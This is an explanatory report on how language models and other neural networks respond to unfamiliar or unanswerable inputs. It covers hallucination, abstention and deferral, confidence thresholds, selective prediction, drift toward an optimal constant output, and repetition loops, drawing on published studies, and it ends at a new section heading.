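# Can developers choose what a language model does when it is out of its depth?

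## Kinds of unfamiliar input and the responses a developer might want

A large language model is a neural network that replies to text with more text, written one word or word fragment at a time. People use these models as general assistants and ask them all sorts of questions, including many that a given model can't answer but responds to anyway. A model's *default* is what it does when it has nothing specific to the input to go on. Often the default is a by-product of training that nobody chose. Developers can also try to install a default on purpose, such as the reply "I don't know". Such a default is a *fallback*.

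For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each reply was a *hallucination*, a confident answer that is false or unsupported by what the model has learned or been given. The model could instead have answered "I don't know" or, if it had learned the season, "some time in autumn". The software around it could have sent the question to a search engine or to a person with the right records. Which response a developer would want depends on the use, since a made-up birthday does little harm in a pub quiz but more on a medical form.

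Developers build such a model in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it better predicts each word fragment in an enormous body of text from the fragments before it. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. *Finetuning* then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised finetuning trains the model to imitate target responses to sample prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure rewards or penalizes each one, and training makes the kinds of responses that score better more likely.

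Pretraining alone is enough to explain the invented birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays. Finetuning gives developers a chance to replace these guesses with a better response.

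### Four ways to be out of one's depth

The wording of the birthday question is ordinary, but the model lacks the fact needed to answer it. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use *unfamiliar* only for inputs like this, which resemble the finetuning examples in style but need knowledge that the pretrained model does not have.

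Some prompts leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. More veterinary knowledge would not help a model answer, because the dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes such underspecified requests, where the problem is clear but a fact about the case is missing, from ambiguous ones, where it is unclear which problem the person means. Ambiguity is probably easier to notice than a missing fact, because the competing readings are in the request itself, while nothing there points to what was left out.

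An input may also be unlike anything in the finetuning data. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on short trivia questions and a user pastes in forty lines of server log. The pretraining data may have included many server logs, but finetuning has not trained the model in what kind of reply to give. Kang and colleagues describe the usual result as nonsense, whereas missing knowledge tends to produce plausible falsehoods. Such an input is called *out-of-distribution*, a term that is ambiguous unless one specifies whether the input differs from the pretraining data or the finetuning data. When networks without pretraining receive inputs far from their training data, their outputs often move toward the *optimal constant solution*, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input.

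Finally, a model can have every relevant fact and complete instructions and still be unable to do the job, as with a long programming task. Models are poor at predicting their own success on such tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewed its finished work and predicted a success rate of 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success before they began command-line tasks, and every model's forecast was too high, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

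The boundaries between these situations are not always clear. A question about an organ that does not exist, for instance, involves neither a gap in the model's knowledge nor a detail that the user could supply. But the distinctions matter because evidence about one situation may not hold for another. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarifying a question reduced a model's uncertainty greatly when the question was ambiguous but only modestly when the model lacked knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, most from 2024, on 20 sets of questions and measured *abstention recall*, the share of cases where the model should abstain in which it does. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set called Known Unknowns to nearly zero on a medical set.

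Newer models show the same unevenness. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical examination questions, each with "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" among the options. The model correctly answered 94.6% of the questions that had a proper answer. When the correct option was missing, it chose "None of the above" 73.9% of the time. But it chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions for which that was the correct choice. The instructions did not indicate that some questions had no answer, which probably explains part of the failure. On the same 162 questions, prompts with a warning had earlier raised the much older GPT-4o's rate of correct "I don't know" choices from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%.

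### Abstaining, deferring, escalating

A model *abstains* when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by saying that it does not know or that information is missing. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, treats abstention as a spectrum from flat refusal to expressions of uncertainty. It also includes refusals of harmful requests, which raise a separate problem because a model may be able to do what it refuses to do.

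To *defer* is to pass the decision to another model or system, and to *escalate* is to stop and bring the matter to a person. Researchers do not use the words consistently. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho write about deferring to clinicians, and *Blind Spots* uses "escalation" for a handover to a stronger model. The distinction is useful because a second model uses computing time, while escalating takes a person's attention and may mean waiting until the next day for a reply.

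Developers have more choices still when a prompt is missing information. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models on problems from which they had removed a necessary premise, and ranked five kinds of reply by reward. Asking for the missing premise earned 1.0, a conditional answer that left the unknown quantity as a variable earned 0.6, and abstaining earned 0.3. Stating an assumption and continuing received −0.3, and silently inventing the missing value received −1.0. This ranking suits the dog's owner, who can weigh the dog or use the answer "5 mg for each kilogram". It would be useless for the birthday question, because the person asking does not have the missing fact either and there is no formula to give.

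### Trigger and response

Any fallback needs a *trigger*, which recognizes the situation, and a *response*, which follows from it. There is some evidence that models separate the two. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage process in which a confidence signal forms and a threshold on that signal then determines whether the model answers. When they artificially strengthened the signal inside Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model abstained less often, and when they weakened the signal, it abstained more often.

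Either part can fail while the other works. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning on incomplete problems, the model noted the missing information in its reasoning in 77.8% of cases but abstained in its final answer in only 63.6%. So in at least 14% of cases, the trigger worked but the model still gave an unsupported answer.

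Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report a much wider gap in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and almost never asked what the person meant. However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may be a general tendency to call questions ambiguous.

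The opposite failure is a response with no working trigger, which is easy to mistake for success. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models factual questions and told them to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded 75%. They abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", the abstention rate rose to 91%. The added line made the response available, but it didn't make the models any more sensitive to when they needed it. With that line in place, raising the required chance from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models must also have withheld many correct answers, because they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when the prompt forbade abstention.

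### When an answer is worth the risk

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what is at stake, and a little algebra makes the dependence exact. Let a right answer earn a reward *r*, let a wrong answer cost a penalty *c*, and let abstaining pay *a*, which is negative if abstaining has a cost. If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Answering is better than abstaining when

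*pr* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *a*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*r* + *c*) > *a* + *c*, and therefore

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (*r* + *c*).

An operator whose model advises travelers on train connections might assign 10 points to a right answer, −30 to a wrong one, which makes the traveler miss a train, and −2 to "I don't know", which makes the traveler call the station. The model should then answer only when its confidence is above (−2 + 30) / (10 + 30), or 70%. At 80% confidence, an answer is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average, which is better than −2. At 60%, it is worth 6 − 12 = −6, so the model should abstain. If trains ran every ten minutes and a wrong answer lost only 5 points, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the model should answer even when it is quite unsure.

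The reward schemes that researchers use in training also imply a confidence threshold for answering. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 60%. In another, they changed the reward for abstaining to −3, which lowers the threshold to zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The same is true of the many benchmarks that give zero for both mistakes and abstentions.

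The rule assumes that *p* is known, but in practice *p* is hard to estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should accept only if its chance of success was above 50%. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. The models' decisions were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have declined.

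### Four outcomes, and why one rate is not enough

A model may answer a question correctly, or abstain when it has no good answer, which is also the right thing to do. It may instead hallucinate, or *over-abstain* by declining a question it could have answered correctly.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The table compares four policies it might follow. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

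| Policy | Right answers | Hallucinations | Right abstentions | Over-abstentions | Abstention recall | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Abstains on a random half | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Knows its limits exactly | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

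A model that always abstains has no hallucinations and perfect abstention recall. It scores the same on these measures as a model that abstains only when it would otherwise be wrong, yet it is useless because it never answers. The random policy halves the number of hallucinations without making any better-informed decisions. Fewer hallucinations or more abstentions alone therefore don't show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

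Even abstention recall needs careful interpretation, because researchers disagree about which cases call for abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues use a label on each question. Wen and colleagues also count answerable questions that the model got wrong, on the reasonable view that it should have abstained on those too.

Real models are harder to compare because they differ in how often they answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Over all questions, the first model hallucinates on 0.05% and answers just under 5% correctly, while the second hallucinates on 8% and answers 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model is better at spotting its own errors, because the second might also reach 99% if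 it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

The way to settle it is to compare risk at equal coverage. This is the method of *selective prediction*, the study of systems that may decline some of their inputs, and it is much older than language models. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out the best confidence threshold for a given cost of abstaining. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are any good, lowers risk with it. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv brought an image classifier's error on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, down to 2% by letting it answer on only 60% of the images. (They counted an answer as wrong only when the true label was missing from the classifier's five best guesses.)

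GPT-6 Sol shows a similar trade-off on the medical questions. It was right on 82.7% of the full set, and on 94.2% of the questions where it stated the highest confidence, which made up 52.8% of the set. Although the model hardly ever chose "I don't know", its stated confidence was a usable signal of its mistakes, and a developer could use it to build a trigger outside the model.

A better trigger for abstaining should improve the trade-off between coverage and risk. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, unchanged and trained a separate component to decide which ones to release. On trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% with a simpler confidence filter to 30.9% with the trained component, and risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Abstaining more often could not have produced this result,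 because it would have lowered coverage. On a second set of questions, not used in training, the component still beat the simpler filter but scored worse than a system that always abstains.

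## What neural networks output far from their training data

Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, which are easier to study than language models because each one has a fixed list of possible answers. A classifier scores each category on its list, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The highest percentage is the classifier's *confidence*. If the list contains only cats, dogs and trucks, the classifier must divide 100% among those three even when the picture shows television static. An even split would be the natural way to signal that nothing on the list fits, but the prevailing view in the 2010s was that networks respond to strange inputs erratically and with far too much confidence.

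### Confident answers to meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a classifier labels as, say, a lion with 99.99% confidence. They searched for images that made the classifier's confidence as high as possible, so their result doesn't show that a typical strange image has the same effect.

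*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports results for inputs that nobody had optimized. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. This is partly because softmax uses exponentials, which turn small differences in score into large differences in percentage. With two categories, a lead of 3 points becomes a confidence of 95%. But the classifier was usually even more confident on real digits, which got the higher confidence in about 90% of random pairings with a noise image. For a classifier of everyday objects, photographs of those objects got higher confidence than pictures of scenery in 95% of such pairings.

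Confidence was a much weaker sign of unfamiliar input when the inputs differed only slightly from the training data. For a program trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech, confidence scored only 61% at distinguishing weblogs from newspaper text, where guessing would score 50%. Confidence was misleading as a probability of being right, but often useful for ranking inputs from familiar to strange.

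Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf gave the pessimistic view firmer support in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). They proved that scaling up almost any input to a classifier that uses ReLU eventually pushes its confidence toward 100%. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which multiplies numbers by *weights*, adds constants called *biases* and applies a simple function to the result. In many image classifiers that function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

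The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions, and that every score is a linear function of the input within each region. Take an image *x* and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The image travels outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many of them, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the score of category *k* is α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ, where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ no longer change. The lead of category *k* over category *j* is

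α(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ).

The top category's lead over the others keeps growing with α unless two categories tie for the steepest slope, and softmax turns this growing lead into confidence near 100%. With two categories and a lead of 0.1α, confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100.

This argument needs inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues checked how much this limit protects against high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cars and cats. They scaled up random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which typically took a factor of about 8. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the noise images.

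Less contrived inputs had a milder effect. The same classifier averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. As in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but it was still far above the 10% that an even split among ten categories would give.

Hein and colleagues also tried to give the network a better default. They added noise images to the training data, altered them to provoke high confidence, and trained the network to split its confidence evenly among the categories when shown them. Confidence on new noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. On photographs of house numbers, which look very different from the training photographs and played no part in the training, it fell from 80% to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs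 resemble the training ones but show objects the classifier had no category for, it stayed at 76%.

### Drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the fall in confidence is one case of a more general pattern. They suggested that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs become more alike and move toward the optimal constant solution, the best single output to give without knowing the input.

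Suppose there are *N* training examples with correct answers *y*ᵢ, and let *L*(*f*, *y*) be the loss for outputting *f* when the correct answer is *y*. The optimal constant solution is

*f*₀ = the value of *f* that minimizes (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ).

The formula depends only on the training answers and the loss function, not on the inputs. Developers choose the loss function, and Kang and colleagues worked out the solution for three common ones.

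| Loss function | What the network outputs | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each category | Each category's share of the training answers |
| Mean squared error | A number | The average of the training answers |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and a margin of uncertainty | The average of the training answers and their spread |

The second row is easy to check. The average squared error of a constant *f* is (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *y*ᵢ)². Its slope is 2(*f* − the average answer), which is zero only when *f* equals the average. If a network learns to estimate age from three photographs of people aged 20, 30 and 70, its optimal constant solution is 40 under squared error, and 40 with a standard deviation of about 22 years under the Gaussian loss. A cross-entropy classifier whose training photographs are 70% cats and 30% dogs has the constant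 solution "70% cat, 30% dog".

Some of these constants show doubt more clearly than others. A user can see from a wide margin around 40, or from a spread-out set of probabilities, that the network has little basis for its output. The number 40 alone looks like any other estimate, so a network trained with squared error could revert completely to its default without anyone noticing.

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets. Five contained photographs of animals or objects, one contained images of skin lesions, one contained faces labeled with ages, and one contained Amazon product reviews. They then evaluated the networks on data that differed from the training data. They used sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object for the ImageNet photographs, images from patients in another country for the skin lesions, and blurry images for the faces.

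They also measured how much each test set differed from the training set. They trained a second, simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, and recorded the average probability it gave that the test examples came from the test set. This score is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs were to the optimal constant solution. The trend held for all three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks (the standard design for images) and a small transformer (the design behind language models).

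The Gaussian networks' predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became stranger, so strange inputs do not simply make all of a network's output numbers smaller. A classifier can't rule out that explanation when its categories are equally common, because equal scores give an even split, which is also the optimal constant solution.

The measurements have weaknesses. The strangeness score can be high for inputs that a network handles well. For example, a test set containing only the red cars from a varied collection of cars would be easy to tell from the full collection, but no harder to classify. The distance from the constant is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't show that any particular strange input causes the drift. The evidence from text comes from a single dataset, and Kang and colleagues kept only the strange reviews that the network had misclassified. Since networks tend to be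 less confident when they are wrong, that selection alone would bring the average output closer to the constant.

### How the input loses its influence

Nobody trained the network to revert to the best guess it could make without seeing the image. Kang and colleagues trace this reversion to how each layer combines its input with its biases. A layer receives a list of numbers φ, called *features*, multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*, adds biases *b*, and passes on a function of *W*φ + *b*. Only *W*φ depends on the image.

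Training shapes the weights to respond to the features that familiar images produce, and those features tend to vary in only a few directions. Strange images produce features that point partly in other directions. For example, a layer might multiply the first of two features by 1 and the second by 0, then add a bias of 0.5. A familiar image with features (10, 1) gives 10.5, while a strange image with features (1, 10) gives only 1.5, even though its features are just as large overall. The next layer receives a weaker signal and may weaken it again. After enough layers, little remains of the image, and the biases largely determine the output.

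Kang and colleagues observed each of these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to most, and the signal *W*φ shrank in the later layers. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed to the output, the result closely matched the optimal constant solution. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

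They also prove parts of this account for a simplified network, under strong assumptions. The network uses ReLU and sorts inputs of limited size into two classes. It has no biases, except in one result, which allows a single bias at the end. It is deeper and wider than necessary to fit the training data, and it is trained in infinitely small steps until the loss reaches zero. Under these conditions, each layer learns to respond almost entirely to a single direction. If the features of strange inputs have almost no component in that direction at some layer, the network's final output will be small.

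The proof assumes that strange inputs have such features. Kang and colleagues do not prove this, but offer it as a hypothesis based on their measurements. The result about the bias has a similar gap. They prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. This matches the optimal constant solution only if those borderline examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the full training set.

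### Turning the drift into abstention

If a network tends to revert to a constant that depends on the loss function, developers can try to choose a loss function whose constant is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tried this with classifiers that can abstain. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0, so the network should answer only if its confidence is above 80%.

Instead of training the network to name the right category, they trained it to predict the reward for each possible action, with mean squared error as the loss. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common categories, always choosing "automobile" would be right a tenth of the time and wrong nine tenths of the time. Its average reward is

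0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The same is true of the other nine categories, while the average reward for abstaining is 0. A network that has reverted fully to the constant therefore abstains.

The network's prediction can change the decision without reverting fully. Suppose the network correctly predicts a reward of +1 for "automobile" on a clear photograph, and that adding noise moves this prediction in a straight line toward −3.5. After a fraction *t* of the way, the predicted reward is 1 − 4.5*t*, which falls below zero once *t* passes about 22%. A modest drift is enough because the penalty for a wrong answer is so heavy.

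An ordinary classifier also drifts, but toward giving each of its ten categories a 10% probability. A system that always picks the most likely category will still pick one when all ten are almost tied. Abstention is never the correct label for a training image, so this classifier's constant solution doesn't include it.

On four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the test images became less like the training images, while the ordinary classifiers almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting networks earned more on unfamiliar ones. They came fairly close to an ideal policy, a classifier whose confidence cutoff Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the unfamiliar test data.

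The comparison somewhat favors the new method. A fairer baseline would have been an ordinary classifier that abstains below 80% confidence, without any calibration on the test data. As its predictions drifted toward an even split, its confidence would eventually fall below the cutoff too. Kang and colleagues argue that two networks with similar performance on familiar images can have very different defaults because they learned from different losses. They don't claim to have the best method for abstaining.

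The example also depends on balanced categories. Suppose a network screens medical scans, 95% of which are healthy, under the same rewards. Always answering "healthy" would earn an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75, more than the 0 for abstaining. The more a strange scan made this network revert to its constant output, the more strongly it would favor "healthy". For this reversion to lead to abstention, the developer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong "healthy" above 19 or change the mix of training examples.

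### When outputs converge and when they run away

Some inputs also do not cause the drift at all. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits slightly in the directions that would most mislead a classifier, a standard way of producing *adversarial* inputs. The altered digits had higher strangeness scores than the originals, but the outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. The features had become larger, perhaps because the alterations brought them closer to the directions the weights respond to.

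The other exception came from image noise, not from an attempt to mislead the network. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, the networks' age estimates drifted toward the constant. When they added isolated bright and dark pixels instead, the estimates moved away from the constant and became higher. The researchers speculate that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strengthened a familiar signal instead of weakening it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had a general way to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input would cause the drift.

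These results can be compatible with Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence rises toward 100%, partly because the two papers study different kinds of faraway input. Hein and colleagues scale inputs up, and in a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every score. Most of Kang and colleagues' inputs are unusual in how they look, and their theorem covers only inputs of limited size. An unusual image can have less influence on the scores because its features align poorly with the network's weights, or more influence because its pixel values are enormous.

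*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader reconciliation. It argues that outputs grow more and more extreme in networks that predict a number with no fixed limits from a few input variables and do nothing to limit their internal signals. Outputs converge in networks with many input variables, a softmax at the end, or *normalization* layers, which rescale the internal signals.

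The main example of an output that keeps growing outside the training range is a small network that learns the function *x*² from values of *x* between −3 and 3. With ReLU, the network continues in a nearly straight line beyond *x* = 3, at roughly 6*x* − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at *x* = 6, and 111 instead of 400 at *x* = 20. Many language models use GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, which does no better. At *x* = 200, a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

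Rocha and colleagues also trained a network with sigmoid functions, which level off for large inputs. Its output stopped growing but settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The optimal constant solution for this task is about 3, the average of *x*² over the training range. So an output can stay within bounds without being near the optimal constant solution.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single normalization layer keeps a network's average output within a finite range, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, the average output grows without limit for some training sets. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. The result is reassuring if the concern is an extreme voltage reaching a robot arm, but it doesn't establish where within the range the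 output will settle.

Softmax alone can't explain the convergence either, since Hein and colleagues' networks had softmax outputs and still approached 100% confidence. Kang and colleagues trained small networks with and without normalization and found the same shrinking signals in both. The features that Rocha and colleagues list do prevent infinite outputs, but the drift toward the constant seems to depend more on how unfamiliar inputs align with the weights.

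Rocha and colleagues argue that convergence may be the more dangerous of the two outcomes, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurd one. They are surely right about a network that estimates age with squared error, but the objection is weaker for the reward-predicting classifiers, because the constant output they converge to is an explicit decision to abstain.

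Their results raise a further problem with making a network abstain whenever an input is far from its training data, because the correct answer is sometimes available there. A ReLU network that learns the function |*x*|, which consists of two straight lines, goes on giving almost exactly the right answer at any distance. In another test, with a more complicated function, Rocha and colleagues found that a model with the correct rule could work out the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. Methods that estimate uncertainty from distance rated those questions as the most uncertain, so a fallback triggered by distance would abstain on them too often.

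### What language models write when they run out of facts

A language model can also be thought of as a classifier whose categories are the word fragments in its vocabulary. If it had no access to the preceding text, its best prediction would be the overall frequency of each fragment in its training data, with "the" near the top. These frequencies are the optimal constant solution for pretraining.

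*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the less certain Pythia 410M, a small open model, was about the next text fragment, the closer its prediction was to the overall frequencies of fragments. Some of this is to be expected, because any prediction that spreads probability over many fragments resembles those frequencies more than a confident prediction does. But the paper also identifies individual units in the network that move predictions toward or away from the frequencies, so the pattern is at least partly due to units that serve this function. Kang's later work describes a similar default in finetuned models, the *blind guess*, which depends on the unfamiliar examples in the finetuning data.

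A model writes a reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a tendency toward common words doesn't tell us what the whole reply will look like. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied whole replies by asking models for more facts than they could supply. They report that a model may repeat itself word for word, produce *degenerate text* (a repetitive pattern with small variations, such as a list of nearly identical web addresses), or hallucinate. They call these "fallback behaviors", but in this report's terms they are defaults, not fallbacks, because nobody installed them deliberately.

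In the main experiment, each prompt introduced a list of 25 items for the model to complete. One began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. Each of the 95 lists had at most 15 correct entries, so no model could complete one correctly. The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and generated the most likely next token unless the experiment required otherwise. Ivgi and colleagues counted a false entry as a hallucination the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that.

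Small Pythia models mostly repeated entries. Larger ones gave more correct answers but also replaced many of the repetitions with new, false entries. In another test, the lists were about people who do not exist, such as a list of manga by the invented artist "Haru Tanemura". None of the models abstained, and about 15% of the entries from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were hallucinations, compared with more than 30% from larger models.

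A model that obeys a request for 25 colors of the Olympic rings has little choice but to repeat or invent something, so Ivgi and colleagues also tested prompts that didn't specify a number. The models were then free to stop, but they usually carried on. Repetitions per list still fell from 16.4 in the smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in the larger ones, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

More pretraining had a similar effect to greater model size. Ivgi and colleagues examined saved copies of one Pythia model from different stages of training. After training on a few billion word fragments, the model mainly repeated itself. With further training, it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Finetuning models to follow instructions also tended to reduce repetition and increase hallucination. The finetuned Llama 3 70B was an exception. It often ended its list early or changed the subject,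 which reduced the number of hallucinations, but about the same proportion of the facts it stated were false.

Within a single reply, models usually went through the same behaviors in reverse order, starting with correct entries, moving on to false ones and ending by repeating themselves. This may explain part of the difference between small and large models, since a small model runs out of facts and plausible inventions sooner and so spends more of the list repeating itself.

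In Ivgi and colleagues' tests, adding randomness to the choice of words made repetition less common, as developers had long known it would, but it also led to more hallucinations and fewer correct answers. This may be worse for users, because a false entry that appears once in a list is easier to miss than "blue" appearing eleven times.

Later research found that repetition persists in stronger models, including *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and often get stuck. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 word fragments at least 20 times. With no randomness in how the models chose each fragment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped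 in 76% of its responses and a related model with 32 billion in 37%. Another small model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found a similar effect of size in failed attempts at such problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model returned repeatedly to steps it had already rejected in 83% of its failures, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 52%.

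Pipis and colleagues' explanation resembles the optimal constant solution. Imagine a maze with five corridors, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the solver takes the correct corridor 70% of the time and returns to the start the other 30%. A model that ignores the details of the maze can't work out which corridor is correct, so it minimizes its training loss by dividing the 70% equally, which gives each corridor 14%. Returning to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely single move. If the model always makes its most likely move, it returns to the start forever, even though the solver in its training examples usually made progress. When Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle of this kind, the models did go in circles.

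Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested a wider range of models on 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. They found no significant relationship between a model's size and its tendency to loop. The kind of training mattered more. A reasoning model based on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 repeated whole statements on 37% of the problems, but the ordinary instruction-following version of the same size never did. Loops of repeated digits occurred in all kinds of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, among the strongest models of 2025, looped on 5% to 7% of these problems but on none of the competition problems.

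These later findings show that more training need not move a model away from repetition. They don't overturn Ivgi and colleagues' ordering for lists of facts, since a long calculation can fail in different ways than a list can. Reasoning models learn from examples full of second attempts and corrections. According to Duan and colleagues, loops of whole statements often begin when a model can't find a solution but keeps trying. The model is then likely to continue with "Wait" or "But maybe I can try", and apparently unlikely to write "I could not solve this".

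Ivgi and colleagues tested whether prompts could reduce hallucination when models ran out of facts. They told the instruction-following models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all of these models hallucinated more than before. For models without instruction finetuning, the prompt included three example lists, each of which ended after the correct answers and moved on to a new topic. Pythia and OLMo models abstained slightly more often but still averaged over seven hallucinations per list. The Llama models learned to change the topic and often did, but hallucinations still made up a larger share of the output in the bigger versions. Ivgi and colleagues left open whether further finetuning on human preferences could make such instructions work.

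## Changing the default of Llama 2 by relabeling questions it could not answer

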